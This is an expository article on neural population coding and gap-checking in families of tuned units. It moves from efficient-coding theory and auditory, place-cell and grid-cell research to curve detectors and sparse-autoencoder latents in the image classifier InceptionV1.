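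Ganguli and Simoncelli suggest that biased sampling may explain some of the mismatch. Experimenters usually find cells by advancing an electrode while presenting stimuli, and they tend to choose stimuli from the middle of the usual range, so they can easily miss cells that prefer extreme values. The effect of this incomplete search would be hard to distinguish from a real scarcity of those cells.

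The test for speed was also weaker than it looks. Speeds in natural scenes are difficult to measure, so Ganguli and Simoncelli inferred the distribution of speeds that would explain human thresholds. The result can therefore show only whether cells and perception agree, not whether either matches the environment.

Artificial filters derived from the photographs behaved much like the cells. The same study applied independent component analysis, which looks for components that vary as independently as possible, to small patches of the photographs. Of the 128 filters this produced, 98 were clearly tuned to both orientation and spatial frequency. The spacing and widths of their tuning curves were broadly consistent with infomax.

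### Turning the training images

A match between brains and photographs doesn't prove that experience with edges causes the bias. Animals reared in darkness can have an even stronger excess of cells that respond most to vertical and horizontal edges. Evolution may have built in the bias, or it may be related to anatomy.

Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set*, tested the role of experience in VGG-16, an image classifier. They trained four copies of the network on upright photographs, four on photographs rotated by 22.5° and four on photographs rotated by 45°. A soft circular mask removed the photographs' vertical and horizontal borders, which would otherwise have revealed the rotation. They then showed each network images filtered to contain a single orientation, with 48 images for each of 180 orientations.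 For each unit, they divided the squared slope of its tuning curve by the variance of its responses to different images, then summed the results across the layer.

When the training photographs were rotated, the bias rotated with them. In the middle and deep layers, Fisher information was highest near the orientations that were most common in training. More units preferred these orientations, and the most narrowly tuned units tended to be among them. Networks with random weights showed little bias, so the square grid of pixels can't explain most of it. Training alone can produce an uneven family of units, at least in this kind of network.

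The shape of the bias did not fit infomax, though, which predicts that Fisher information should peak exactly at vertical and horizontal. In the deep layers, it peaked about 5° to either side and dipped at the orientations themselves, because many narrow tuning curves peaked at exactly the same orientation, where their slopes are zero. An auditor who plotted Fisher information would therefore find a gap where the units are most crowded. Henderson and Serences suggest that a network trained to classify objects may benefit more from detecting common orientations than from measuring them precisely.

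The results also depended on the test images. The first layer showed almost no bias when tested with filtered photographs, but many of its units preferred vertical or horizontal when tested with fine gratings. Units in early layers respond to only tiny parts of an image, and the filtered photographs may have contained too little fine detail to reveal their preferences. The analysis of preferred orientations left out the roughly 30% of units whose tuning curves a single bump fitted poorly. In the first layer, the average responses to different orientations lay close to a circle traced by one sine and one cosine, as in the two-unit code that has no tiles.

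Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, also found that object-recognition networks are more sensitive to common features. They showed mathematically that gradient descent, the standard training method, produces this effect even when the network has no shortage of units, because common features have more influence on learning. An uneven family is therefore weak evidence that a network has optimised its use of a limited budget.

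The effect may also be temporary. Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, point out that Benjamin's group demonstrated it in a network trained to reproduce its input, and that it faded once training had fully converged. With no constraint requiring an efficient code, the network eventually learned to reproduce every orientation equally well. Henderson and Serences also found that the overall bias in VGG-16 shrank between 100,000 and 400,000 training steps, though it did not disappear.

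Jeon and colleagues built a network that must compress each image of a striped patch into five numbers and then reconstruct the image from them. They trained it mostly on stripes near vertical and horizontal, and the square root of its Fisher information peaked at those orientations, as infomax predicts. Five numbers are too few for much of a tiling. Instead, the numbers change quickly as the stripes turn near vertical and horizontal, and slowly in between. A network can therefore match the efficient-coding prediction for information without containing the family of bell-shaped units that Ganguli and Simoncelli used to derive it.

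### Cells that prefer impossible sounds

A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, and mammals use this time difference to work out where the sound came from. The largest possible difference depends on head size, and is about 690 microseconds in humans and 120 in gerbils.

In Lloyd Jeffress's classic theory, cells tile the range of sound directions. Each cell receives signals from both ears through fibres with different delays, and it fires most when those delays cancel the difference between the sound's arrival times at the two ears. Cells with different delays prefer different directions, and their preferred time differences lie mostly within the range the head can produce.

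Harper and McAlpine (2004) varied the preferred time differences of a model population to find those that minimised its error across the natural range. For small heads or low-pitched sounds, the best preferences formed two groups, one beyond each end of that range.

The reason is the width of the tuning curves. Because a pure tone repeats every cycle, a cell's response to the time difference rises and falls over one cycle of the tone. At 500 hertz a cycle lasts 2,000 microseconds, and the gerbil's natural range, from −120 to 120 microseconds, covers 12% of it. A cell that preferred zero would stay near the flat top of its curve across that range. A cosine curve is steepest a quarter of a cycle from its peak, so a cell that is most sensitive to changes straight ahead should prefer about 500 microseconds, roughly four times the largest difference the gerbil's head can produce.

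For a large head and a high-pitched sound, the model predicts an even spread of preferences, much like Jeffress's. At 1,500 hertz a cycle lasts 667 microseconds, so the human range of −690 to 690 microseconds covers two whole cycles, and every part of the cycle occurs naturally.

Harper, Scott and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency and Head*, checked these predictions in five species. The model gives a frequency for each species below which all preferences should lie outside the natural range:

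| Species | Largest time difference (microseconds) | Frequency limit (hertz) | Preferences outside the range, below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo rat | 105 | 1,143 | 86% |
| Gerbil | 120 | 1,000 | 82% |
| Guinea pig | 245–330 | 369 | 73% |
| Cat | 250–325 | 387 | 73% |
| Macaque | 470–575 | 209 | 65% |

In the three larger species, the arrangement changed with frequency, roughly as predicted. A central group appeared first, and then two groups inside the natural range. Above about 1,000 hertz, the macaque preferences were not significantly different from an even spread. The data were far more scattered than the model, and some predicted groups did not appear, such as a central one in macaques between 800 and 1,000 hertz. Harper and colleagues also added a mirror image of each data set, assuming that every cell has a counterpart with the opposite preference. This makes one off-centre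 group look like two, so the symmetry in their plots comes partly from this assumption. The mirroring doesn't affect the percentages in the table.

In the model, straight ahead is among the directions that the population represents best for low-pitched sounds. But few gerbil cells prefer low-pitched sounds from straight ahead, so an auditor who expected Jeffress's tiling might conclude that the animal barely represents them. For example, two cells might peak a quarter of a cycle to either side of zero, with responses 1 + sin x and 1 − sin x, where x is the time difference expressed as an angle in the cycle. Neither peak lies in the natural range, so a histogram of preferences would show a large gap there. A plot of coverage would show no gap, because the two responses sum to 2 everywhere. The difference between them, 2 sin x, gives the direction.

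The auditor could also err by testing only natural sounds. Within the natural range, one response rises steadily and the other falls. The peaks appear only when an experimenter uses headphones to present time differences that no real sound source could produce.

There is some evidence that the human brain locates sounds by comparing two groups of cells. If it reads direction from the difference between their firing rates, a softer sound should lower both rates, shrink the difference and seem closer to the middle, whereas loudness shouldn't matter if it reads direction from which cells in a tiling respond. Ihlefeld, Alamatsaz and Shapley (2019), in *Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity*, found that people hear softer sounds closer to the middle.

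A stretch of stimulus space can also have no cells tuned to it because the signal never reaches the brain. In ferrets, fibres in the auditory nerve follow the timing of a sound wave less well between 1 and 3 kilohertz. *Behavioural sensitivity to binaural spatial cues in ferrets* concludes that this probably sets the highest frequency at which ferrets can use time differences between the ears in pure tones.

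### Curves that rise without a peak

Some tuning curves have no peak even when the experimenter tests the full range. Many cells respond more strongly as contrast or pressure on the skin increases. Salinas tried to explain this by considering how the rest of the brain uses the responses.

In the model, a few noisy sensory cells drive a larger number of motor cells through weighted sums. Salinas chose the motor cells' target responses and searched for the sensory tuning curves that gave the smallest error with the best possible weights. The best sensory curves had peaks when the motor responses went up and down across the stimulus range, and steadily rose or fell when the motor responses did. Changing only how often each stimulus occurred never produced steadily rising or falling curves.

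This fits a rough distinction between variables that often affect how likely an animal is to act, such as contrast and loudness, and variables that usually don't, such as the orientation of a bar. Others, such as an object's depth relative to the point where the eyes are looking, fall in between. An object much nearer or farther than that point tends to call for one particular eye movement, while an object close to it allows many different actions. For depth, the model produced a mixture of peaked curves, rising and falling curves, and curves with a peak on top of a slope. Recordings from area V4 of the visual cortex contain the same mixture.

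Cells whose responses keep rising all prefer the top of the range, so a list of preferred values would show an auditor one crowded tile and a long gap below it. Plotting where each curve rises is a better check. In Ganguli and Simoncelli's theory for such curves, the slopes, rather than the responses, tile the range. Infomax again makes their density proportional to p, but the gain is no longer constant. High stimulus values activate nearly every cell, which takes many spikes, so the cells that start responding at low values should have lower gains.

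Shao, Meister and Gjorgjieva (2023) studied populations that mix rising and falling response curves in *Efficient population coding of sensory stimuli*. Each cell responds to changes over its own part of the stimulus range, and when all cells have the same maximum firing rate, the best thresholds divide the stimulus distribution in a regular way. The maximum information is the same for any mix of rising and falling curves, including all of one kind, but an equal mix needs fewer spikes. A search that finds only rising curves therefore hasn't necessarily missed any falling ones.

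An animal's needs may also determine how precise its code is. Salinas cites data on the smallest difference in sound direction that 24 mammal species can detect, which ranges from about 1° in humans and elephants to about 30° in mice and horses. This threshold has a correlation of 0.92 with the width of the area of sharpest vision, but only −0.31 with the sharpness of vision itself. An animal that sees well only in a small area has to turn its eyes accurately toward a sound. A mouse's coarse code for direction may therefore be complete for its purposes.

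### Which goal does a code serve?

One objection to this flexibility is that a researcher who chooses the goal after seeing the tuning curves can call almost any arrangement efficient and almost any gap expected.

Bats have cells tuned to the delay of an echo, and the tuning curves get wider as the preferred delay gets longer, much as tuning widens for larger counts in a language model that tracks character counts. Two explanations could account for the widening in bats. Salinas's model produced it by assuming that a bat must manoeuvre faster as it closes in on its prey. Uneven stimulus probabilities could also produce it, but the effect was weak, needed a lot of noise, and required nearby targets to be much more common than distant ones.

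Two different goals can predict the same spacing. Discrimax makes density d proportional to √p if the gain is free to vary. If every cell must have the same gain and the goal is to minimise the average threshold rather than the average squared threshold, the quantity to minimise is ∫ p/d ds, and the optimum is again d ∝ √p. Counting cells can't distinguish the two explanations, but measuring the cells' gains could.

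Rast and Drugowitsch (2020), in *Adaptation Properties Allow Identification of Optimized Neural Codes*, argue that the way to tell goals apart is to change the stimuli and see how the code adapts. They picture the population's responses as points along a fixed curve. Adaptation can change how fast the responses move along the curve as the stimulus changes, but not the curve itself. The code has a goal, which depends on Fisher information, and may also have a cost, which depends on activity. Both affect the result. Under infomax, for instance, a cost changes I ∝ p² into

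I(s) ∝ p(s)² exp(2λC(s))

where C(s) is the average cost of the response to s, and λ reflects how tight the limit on activity is. Someone who ignored the cost would measure a departure from p² and wrongly reject infomax.

Their test for a cost on activity is to present all stimuli equally often and let the code adapt. If activity has no cost, Fisher information should become the same for every stimulus, whatever the coding objective. Any remaining unevenness must come from the cost.

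A researcher could test for infomax by changing the stimulus distribution and measuring how often the population uses each just-distinguishable step along the curve. This frequency is proportional to p/√I. Under infomax without a cost, √I doubles wherever p doubles, so the population uses every step equally often. If the goal is instead to minimise the average squared threshold on a fixed curve, √I grows only as the cube root of p. The population then uses steps at a stimulus that is twice as common about 1.6 times as often, and steps at one that is four times as common about 2.5 times as often. With or without a cost, infomax is the only goal for which the pattern of use stays the same when the stimulus distribution changes.

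Rast and Drugowitsch also propose an experiment that could recover both the goal and the cost. The researcher first presents all stimuli equally often, measures how often the population uses each part of the curve, and uses those frequencies as the next stimulus distribution. The researcher repeats this until the distribution stops changing. The code is then equally precise for all stimuli, and the distribution depends on the cost but not on the goal. The researcher can therefore work out the cost from the final distribution, then use it to work out the goal from the first round.

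Some real neurons have passed the infomax test, at least approximately. H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly, stretches or compresses its response when the range of speeds changes, so the distribution of its firing rates stays the same. The full experiment is more demanding because it needs a code that adapts quickly to a single variable. Rast and Drugowitsch demonstrated one of its steps, estimating the curve's use, only on simulated responses.

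Researchers can choose the training data for an artificial network. Henderson and Serences's rotations can't separate infomax from discrimax, because turning the photographs moves the common orientations without changing how common they are, and both goals predict the same shift. A better experiment would train one network on images in which vertical edges are twice as common as oblique ones, and another on images in which they are four times as common. In Ganguli and Simoncelli's version of the theory, the ratio of Fisher information at vertical to that at oblique should rise from 4 to 16 under infomax, but only from 1.4 to 2 under discrimax. Training a new network can also change the curve itself, which Rast and Drugowitsch assume stays fixed, so their tests would need to be modified.

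## Place cells and grid cells: coverage of an unknown space

In the retina, the visual cortex and the auditory system, researchers knew which variable to plot before they looked for gaps, but often the variable is unknown. For example, someone who groups SAE latents by which ones are active together may find a clear family without knowing what it covers, which makes a gap hard to define.

Experimenters can use place cells to test whether units' activity can substitute for knowing the variable they represent. Place cells respond to an animal's location, so an experimenter can try to reconstruct the floor plan from their activity alone and then compare it with the real floor. This can reveal a hole in the coverage, but explaining the hole usually takes other evidence.

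### A shape built from joint firing

A place cell fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, the cell's place field, and is mostly silent elsewhere. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky discovered such cells in the hippocampus of rats. In a box a metre wide, a rat's place fields are typically 20 to 25 centimetres across. They overlap and together cover the floor. Unlike in the retina, neighbouring cells need not have neighbouring fields, so a cell's position in the brain doesn't show which patch it covers. Researchers have since compared place cells with features that track character counts in a language model.

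Curto and Itskov (2008), in *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, start from the fact that cells that fire together probably have overlapping fields. They divide a recording into windows of 250 milliseconds and list the cells that fire at six or more times their average rate in each window. Each such list is a cell group. From the groups they build a shape in which every cell is a point. A group of two adds a line between two points, a group of three adds a filled triangle, a group of four adds a solid tetrahedron, and so on. They then count the shape's holes. With only points and lines, the number of loops is

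loops = lines − points + pieces

where "pieces" means separate parts. Filled triangles can then close some of these loops.

The nerve theorem, a result in topology, justifies this. If every field, and every region where fields overlap, is a single piece with no holes, then the shape built from the cell groups has the same number of pieces and holes as the area the fields cover. Convex fields, in which a straight line between any two points stays inside the field, always meet this condition. *What can topology tell us about the neural code?* (Curto, 2016) gives an example that fails it, a ring in which two of the fields overlap in two separate places. The cell groups record that the two cells fire together but not that they do so in two places, so the ring's hole is missing from the shape.

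Curto and Itskov tested the method on simulated rats in five environments with zero to four holes. They ran 300 trials, each time covering every environment with 70 randomly placed fields. With little noise, nearly all the hole counts were right, and more than half were still right when 10% of each cell's spikes occurred at random times. But the simulated fields covered the whole floor by design because the method assumes full coverage, and a completeness check has to test that assumption.

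### Six fields on a track

Suppose six place cells on a circular track have fields 80° wide, centred 60° apart. Each field overlaps only its two neighbours. A graph with a point for each field and a line for each overlap has six points and six lines, so it has 6 − 6 + 1 = 1 loop, which matches the track.

Removing one cell from the recording also removes its two lines, which leaves 4 − 5 + 1 = 0 loops. The other five cells form a chain, just as they would if the rat had been running back and forth on a track with two ends.

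With wider fields, the loop test can miss the loss of a cell. If each field is 150° wide, every point on the track lies in two or three fields, and each cell fires with all the others except the one opposite. The shape then has 12 lines and six filled triangles, one for each run of three neighbours. The lines make 12 − 6 + 1 = 7 loops, and the triangles fill six of them, so one remains. Dropping a cell leaves five points, eight lines and three triangles, which still make one loop. Only the loss of two neighbouring cells would break it. The test therefore misses a fall in coverage from three cells to one, which a plot of summed responses would reveal. Curto and Itskov think it almost certain that the hippocampus covers any explored space many times over, so a hole in a place-cell map is more likely to come from the recording than from the brain.

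The wide fields also show why it matters to record which groups of three cells fire together. A researcher who recorded only pairs might fill in every triangle whose three sides were present. That would add two triangles joining alternate cells around the track, although the three cells in each triangle never all fire at once. The result is the surface of an octahedron, which has a hollow interior but no loop. de Silva and Ghrist (2007), in *Coverage in sensor networks via persistent homology*, use the same octahedron as an example of a phantom hole.

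### A hole in an open arena

The next example is a round arena 38 centimetres across, with no obstacles and seven fields. Each field is 20 centimetres across, except where the wall cuts it off. One is in the middle, and the other six are centred 15 centimetres from its centre. Each outer field overlaps its two neighbours and the central field. That makes 12 lines and 12 − 7 + 1 = 6 loops, and six triangles fill them all. Like the arena, the resulting shape has no holes.

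Without the central cell, six points and six lines remain, so the shape has one loop. The loop corresponds to a patch about 11 centimetres across that no recorded cell covers. But the arena has no hole there, and the rat can walk across the patch.

The cell groups are now the same as those from the intact circular track. In both cases, six cells each fire alone and with two neighbours. No calculation from this list can show whether a cell or a place is missing, because the nerve theorem describes only the area that the recorded fields cover.

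The order of firing might help distinguish an uncovered patch from a real hole in the space. If a rat crosses the uncovered patch at 10 centimetres per second, all six cells are silent for about a second, and then a cell on the far side fires. On a circular track, or around a pillar, activity passes only between neighbours. The list of cell groups omits both the silences and the order. This is an inference from the geometry that Curto and Itskov did not test, and it works only if the rat crosses the middle.

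Some knowledge of where the space ends can also help. de Silva and Ghrist consider sensors scattered over an area, each of which detects only which other sensors are in range and whether it is near a boundary. This information is sometimes enough to prove that the sensors cover everything except a strip along the boundary. *Failure Filtrations for Fenced Sensor Networks* (Munch, Shapiro and Harer, 2011) describes a simpler version for an area without holes. The sensors along its edge form a closed loop, or fence, and if triangles of sensors in range of one another fill in the fence, the area is covered. In the arena, the six outer cells are the fence, and the triangles fill it only when the central cell is present.

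The test can prove coverage but can't prove that there is a gap. It also requires identifying the fence and knowing that the space has no inner edge, which is easy for a walled arena but much harder for a variable that nobody has identified. Munch and colleagues also consider sensors that fail at random, much as a search might miss units at random. The probability that these losses invalidate the proof is probably too hard to calculate exactly for a large network.

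### Mice that avoid the middle

In real recordings, holes can have another cause. Sorokin, Ayzenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Topology of cognitive maps*, recorded from the hippocampus of four mice that explored arenas with one, two or three obstacles. Each session lasted 10 to 12 minutes and yielded at most about 500 neurons. The researchers looked for loops in joint firing and, with a second method, in the pattern of activity over time. Both methods found loops, but neither reliably gave the number of obstacles. Joint firing gave many more loops than obstacles, partly because a mouse can run around two or three obstacles at once. The loops that both methods recovered best ran along the walls.

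Mice prefer to stay near walls, so the recordings contained little activity from the middle of the arena. A mouse that never entered the middle would produce a hole there even if the floor was open and the recording included every cell. An auditor therefore has to check that the animal, or the set of test inputs, has visited the whole space. Sorokin and colleagues concluded that they had too few neurons to recover the arena's full topology. They also point out that you can't tell from activity alone whether a cell's field meets the nerve theorem's condition.

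Before counting holes, it makes sense to check that the cells represent a single space. *Spatial representability of neuronal activity* develops tests for this, and Curto and Itskov's simulations include a simple version. When they pooled cells from different environments, the result always had higher-dimensional holes, which a flat floor can't have. Such holes could indicate that a supposed family contains units that don't belong together.

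Joint firing may also help find variables nobody has thought of, which a tiling of a known variable can't do. *Using persistent homology to reveal hidden information in neural data* (2015) proposes fitting a statistical model to each cell's activity, removing the part that known variables explain, and looking for a shape in what is left. If a loop remains, the cells may also represent an unknown circular variable.

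### Grid cells and the torus

Grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each fires at many places that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Cells in the same module have patterns with nearly the same spacing and orientation but different phases, meaning one cell's pattern is a shifted copy of another's. Spacing differs between modules. A complete family covers every phase in every module.

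Losing one grid cell would thin the coverage at many places on a floor plan but leave at most one gap on a plot of phase. The space of phases can be pictured as one hexagonal tile of the repeating pattern. An animal that leaves the tile through one side enters an identical tile through the opposite side, so the two sides represent the same phases. Gluing each pair of opposite sides together gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Curto points out that grid cells violate the nerve theorem's condition on the floor, where each cell's field is in many pieces, but meet it on the torus, where each field is a single piece.

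A missing grid-cell module leaves no gap in coverage. He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, treat modules as rings that all advance one position per step. Rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions have only 28 units in total but return to the same combination only after 2,310 steps. Without the ring of 11, one unit in each remaining ring still responds at every step, so coverage looks complete, but steps 210 apart now activate the same units. A coverage plot wouldn't show this confusion between distant values, so an auditor would have to look for it separately.

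Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, showed that activity in a module lies on a torus. They recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and identified six modules, each with 66 to 189 grid cells. They excluded grid cells that were also tuned to head direction, which left 65 to 149 cells per module for the recordings of rats foraging in an open box.

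Gardner and colleagues used the cells' firing rates rather than overlaps between fields. They treated the firing rates of all the cells at one moment as the coordinates of a point, so a recording gave a cloud of points. They reduced the cloud to six dimensions, placed a small ball around each point, enlarged all the balls together, and noted which holes lasted longest. A torus should have one piece, two independent loops (one around the tube and one around the central hole) and one hollow interior. All six modules had these four features. Each lasted longer than any feature of its kind in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, made by shifting each cell's spikes in time by a random amount.

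Other shapes can have the same number of holes, so Gardner and colleagues also used the two loops to assign each moment a position on the torus. Nearly every cell fired at a single location on it. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted the cells' firing in the open box better than position on the floor did.

The torus also persisted when the surroundings changed. On a track shaped like a wagon wheel, the cells' hexagonal patterns were distorted, but all six tori remained. Each cell kept roughly the same position on the torus, shifting by 31.5° on average, compared with 135.8° for randomly paired cells. During sleep, when the rats weren't moving through any space, the torus appeared in five modules in REM sleep and four in slow-wave sleep.

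These results are the best evidence that activity alone can reveal an unfamiliar stimulus space. The rats' box was a plain square, and plotting the torus against the floor would have made little sense. But the search also relied on the rats' positions, because Gardner and colleagues had picked out the grid cells by looking for repeating patterns in maps of where each cell fired on the floor.

Finding a torus doesn't show that the list of cells is complete. The electrodes reached only some of each module's cells, and as few as 65 were enough to reveal the torus. In principle, four units could trace out a torus by encoding the sine and cosine of two angles.

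Failure to find a torus is also weak evidence that cells are missing. One module showed no torus in sleep, perhaps because the recording contained only 72 of its cells. In another, all 111 cells showed no torus in slow-wave sleep, but a subset of 69 that fire in bursts did, so leaving cells out made the shape clearer. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* confirms in simulations that detection depends on the number of cells. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, small random shifts in spike times also destroyed the torus, although the cells kept their hexagonal maps. A simulated square grid also gave a torus, so finding one doesn't show which repeating pattern the cells have.

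### Silent cells

Many cells that could be place cells have no field in the environment where researchers test them. *CA1 pyramidal cells have diverse biophysical properties* reports that 30% to 70% of the main excitatory cells in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, have no field when an animal explores a maze. Place fields appeared in silent cells when experimenters injected current into them, so the cells were evidently receiving information about location but needed more excitation to fire. About 20% of silent cells abruptly become place cells on their own.

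The place cells active in one maze can therefore cover it without a gap even when half of the population is missing from the list, so full coverage doesn't show how many other cells exist.

Testing more environments reveals more place cells. *Effects of Novelty and Temporal Distance on Postexperience Spike Patterns* covers recordings from rats in five rooms. Of 267 cells in CA1, 205 counted as place cells, which leaves 23% without a field in any room. If 70% of cells were silent in each room and every cell had the same chance of being active, only 17% should have stayed silent in all five. Some cells are probably much less likely than others to have a field anywhere, so each added room would reveal fewer new place cells. A larger arena should also reveal more, since it gives each cell more places to fire.

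The active cells may change even within one session. Sorokin and colleagues found that the groups of cells active at the beginning and end of a recording were almost unrelated, so a gap in coverage early on may fill later.

### Cells with several fields

Experiments in larger arenas also show that place cells do not generally have only one field. *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus* describes cells in three parts of the hippocampus that had several irregularly arranged fields in a large box. In a cylinder 5.6 times smaller, the vast majority of these cells had only one. A theory of grid cells can predict where a cell's other fields should be, but there is no comparable theory for place cells, whose extra fields follow no known pattern.

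Cells like these can create false holes. Suppose that two fields on opposite sides of the earlier track with six narrow fields belong to the same cell. The shape now has five points and six lines, so it has 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 loops, although the track has one and nothing is missing.

Curto and Itskov found a partial remedy, which is to treat a cell as two if the groups that contain it fall into two separate clusters. This requires other cells to cover each of its fields. It fails on the six-field track because the cell fires alone in the middle of both fields, so the two middles look identical and join what should be separate clusters. With denser coverage, the remedy worked when up to 10% of simulated cells had two fields, roughly the share seen in boxes a metre wide. In the large box, where cells typically had several fields, the method would face a much harder problem than in any of these simulations.

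Environments also share place cells. *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population* reports on 629 CA1 place cells in four environments, the largest covering 8.75 square metres, and many were active in more than one. The number of places an animal can represent is therefore not limited to the number of its place cells, so neither count can serve as a target for the other.

### Irregular codes

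Several peaks per cell may even be an advantage. Blanco Malerba, Pieropan and colleagues (2022), in *Random Compressed Coding with Neurons*, modelled a large layer of sensory cells with evenly spaced, bell-shaped tuning curves uⱼ(x), which feeds a much smaller second layer through random weights:

vᵢ(x) = Σ Wᵢⱼ uⱼ(x)

The second layer's tuning curves vᵢ(x) rise and fall irregularly, with many peaks. As the stimulus changes, the layer's activity follows a long, winding path, so even a small change in the stimulus moves the activity a long way, which makes the code precise. But two distant parts of the path may come close together, and a little noise can then make one stimulus look like a completely different one. Wider curves in the first layer smooth out the path, which makes these large errors rarer but small errors bigger, so the best width balances the two kinds of error.

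At that balance, the typical error falls exponentially as the second layer grows, so adding a fixed number of cells halves it each time. With ordinary bell-shaped tuning, the error falls as 1/√N for N cells, so halving it takes four times as many cells. If the tuning widths adjust too, the error falls as 1/N, and halving it takes twice as many. Blanco Malerba and colleagues fitted the model to recordings from monkey motor cortex, which also has complex tuning curves, and concluded that these cells may use a random code of this kind.

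A coverage check is of little use for this code. The summed response rises and falls by chance even when every unit is present. Theory can't predict what a missing unit's curve should look like, because other random curves would have worked equally well. Losing a unit would make errors more likely across the whole range instead of leaving one region uncovered. An auditor could test how accurately the known units determine the stimulus and look for occasional large errors, but this would show whether the information is complete, not whether the list of units is. The check may still work one layer earlier, because in this model the cells that feed the irregular code form an ordinary, even tiling.

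## Curve detectors in an image classifier

In the irregular code that Blanco Malerba and colleagues modelled, knowing most of the units doesn't help predict the rest. Curve detectors are much more predictable, because rotating one by some angle gives another member of the family. Those in InceptionV1 are also the clearest case in which researchers noticed gaps in a family and someone later found units that fit them.

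InceptionV1 learned to name the objects in photographs from ImageNet. It is a convolutional network, so it applies each detector, here called a "neuron", at every position in an image, whereas the retina needs a separate copy for each position. Ten neurons in its fifth layer, mixed3b, respond to curves.

### Ten neurons and two large gaps

A team at OpenAI studied these neurons in 2020. They first had to show that the neurons detect curves, because many of the images that excited one of them most were of clocks. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. The neuron had mostly responded strongly to images with a curve in the right orientation. Many of the apparent exceptions contained faint curves that he had missed.

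The team measured tuning by rotating images that excited one neuron and recording how the others responded. As one neuron's response faded, another's grew. The team also drew artificial curves, and some produced responses 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average. The neurons were sensitive to orientation but tolerated a wide range of radii and colours.

The team plotted the results radially, with the curve's orientation as the angle and the neuron's response as the distance from the centre. The ten neurons form a ring of petals, with two large gaps at the top and some smaller ones at the bottom, yet the team reported that the family spans all orientations.

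Both can be true because the tuning curves are wide. A neuron's response falls to about zero when a curve is 45° away from its preferred orientation. Suppose the response falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over those 45°, and the ten neurons are evenly spaced, 36° apart. Coverage is then between 1.2 and 1.4 everywhere. Without one of the neurons, coverage at its preferred orientation drops from 1.4 to 0.4, with the remaining 0.4 coming from weak responses in its two neighbours. There would be an 18° range of curves that excite none of the remaining neurons only if two adjacent neurons were missing.

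The same family will also seem to have narrower gaps when the researcher tests it with tighter curves. A tight curve contains more orientations than a shallow one, so it excites each neuron over a wider range of angles.

The OpenAI team partly explained the gaps. The layer also contains "double curve" neurons, which the team had left out of the family of ten. Each of these neurons responds to curves in two very different orientations, and they help fill the gaps.

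### New curve detectors in the gaps

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing detectors with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Mixed3b has several branches with filters of different sizes, and earlier work had found the curve detectors concentrated in the 5×5 branch. Gorton trained an SAE on that branch alone, with eight times as many latents as neurons. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet image. Most positions show something like plain background and produce little activity, so Gorton sampled the more active ones more often.

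Gorton then tested the latents on drawn curves, as the OpenAI team had done with the neurons. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons. This was a useful check, because an SAE that couldn't recover the known curve detectors would be a poor guide to unknown ones. Other latents responded to curves at orientations between those of the neurons, filling several of the gaps.

This is the kind of result that a tiling check should produce, but it is a small one. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and offers the latents as examples, without trying to defend a general trend systematically. The plots show only some of the new curve detectors, and Gorton doesn't count how many there are or how many gaps they leave. Ten preferred orientations chosen at random would also leave some gaps. An SAE can also impose a tiling that the network doesn't have.

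If new latents appeared in equal numbers at every orientation, some would land in the gaps whether or not anything was missing there. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers marked the gaps in advance, trained several SAEs, and compared the number of new latents inside the gaps with the number outside.

Gorton also didn't test whether the network uses the new latents. The layer after mixed3b offers a way to test this. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes detectors in that layer for large circles, which combine the responses of curve detectors. A circle includes curves at every orientation, so if a new latent is a real part of the family, removing its contribution from the activations should weaken the circle detectors' response, mostly to the part of the circle with the matching orientation.

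### One neuron, two curves

Gorton also used the SAE to decompose one of the double-curve neurons, mainly into three latents. Two of them each respond to one of the curves, and the third still responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an artifact of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the highest activation of the third latent fell and those of the two single-curve latents rose.

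This fits the idea that the neuron holds two features in superposition, but the penalty might produce the same trend without superposition. Suppose a curve activates both the double-curve neuron and a second neuron that responds to that curve alone, each with a strength of 1. An SAE with one latent per neuron needs two activations of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent that points along both neurons needs one activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The stronger the penalty, the more it favors the single latent, which responds to just one of the curves.

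The split shows that the branch's other neurons carry enough information to tell the two curves apart, since the SAE had no other information, but not that the network treats them as separate features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a neuron that responds to unrelated things is not proof of superposition, and that methods like SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

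### How many copies to expect

The reason to expect more curve detectors in the first place is symmetry. A curve is still a curve when someone turns the photograph, and if curves in every orientation are about equally common and equally useful, a network that detects one should detect the others. Olah and colleagues describe this using equivariance, which has a compact definition:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

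Here x is the image, f(x) is the list of neural responses, and g is a rotation. Rotating the image shifts each neuron's response to the next neuron in the family. For ten evenly spaced curve detectors, this holds for rotations by multiples of 36°.

Convolution copies each detector across the image, which guarantees a similar symmetry for position, but nothing in InceptionV1's design does the same for rotation. The network has to learn each rotated copy from the training images, so it may not learn them all. Olah and colleagues mention families with "holes" where a copy is missing, and say a member may also be wired a little differently from the rest.

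The number of copies to expect depends on the feature's own symmetry. A line looks the same after half a turn, so it has half as many distinct rotations as a curve. In general, the number of distinct copies is the number of transformations divided by the number that leave the feature unchanged. With 16 rotations, 22.5° apart, and a mirror image of each, there are 32 transformations:

| Feature | Transformations that leave it unchanged | Distinct copies |
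|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 1 | 32 |
| Curve | 2 | 16 |
| S-shaped curve | 2 | 16 |
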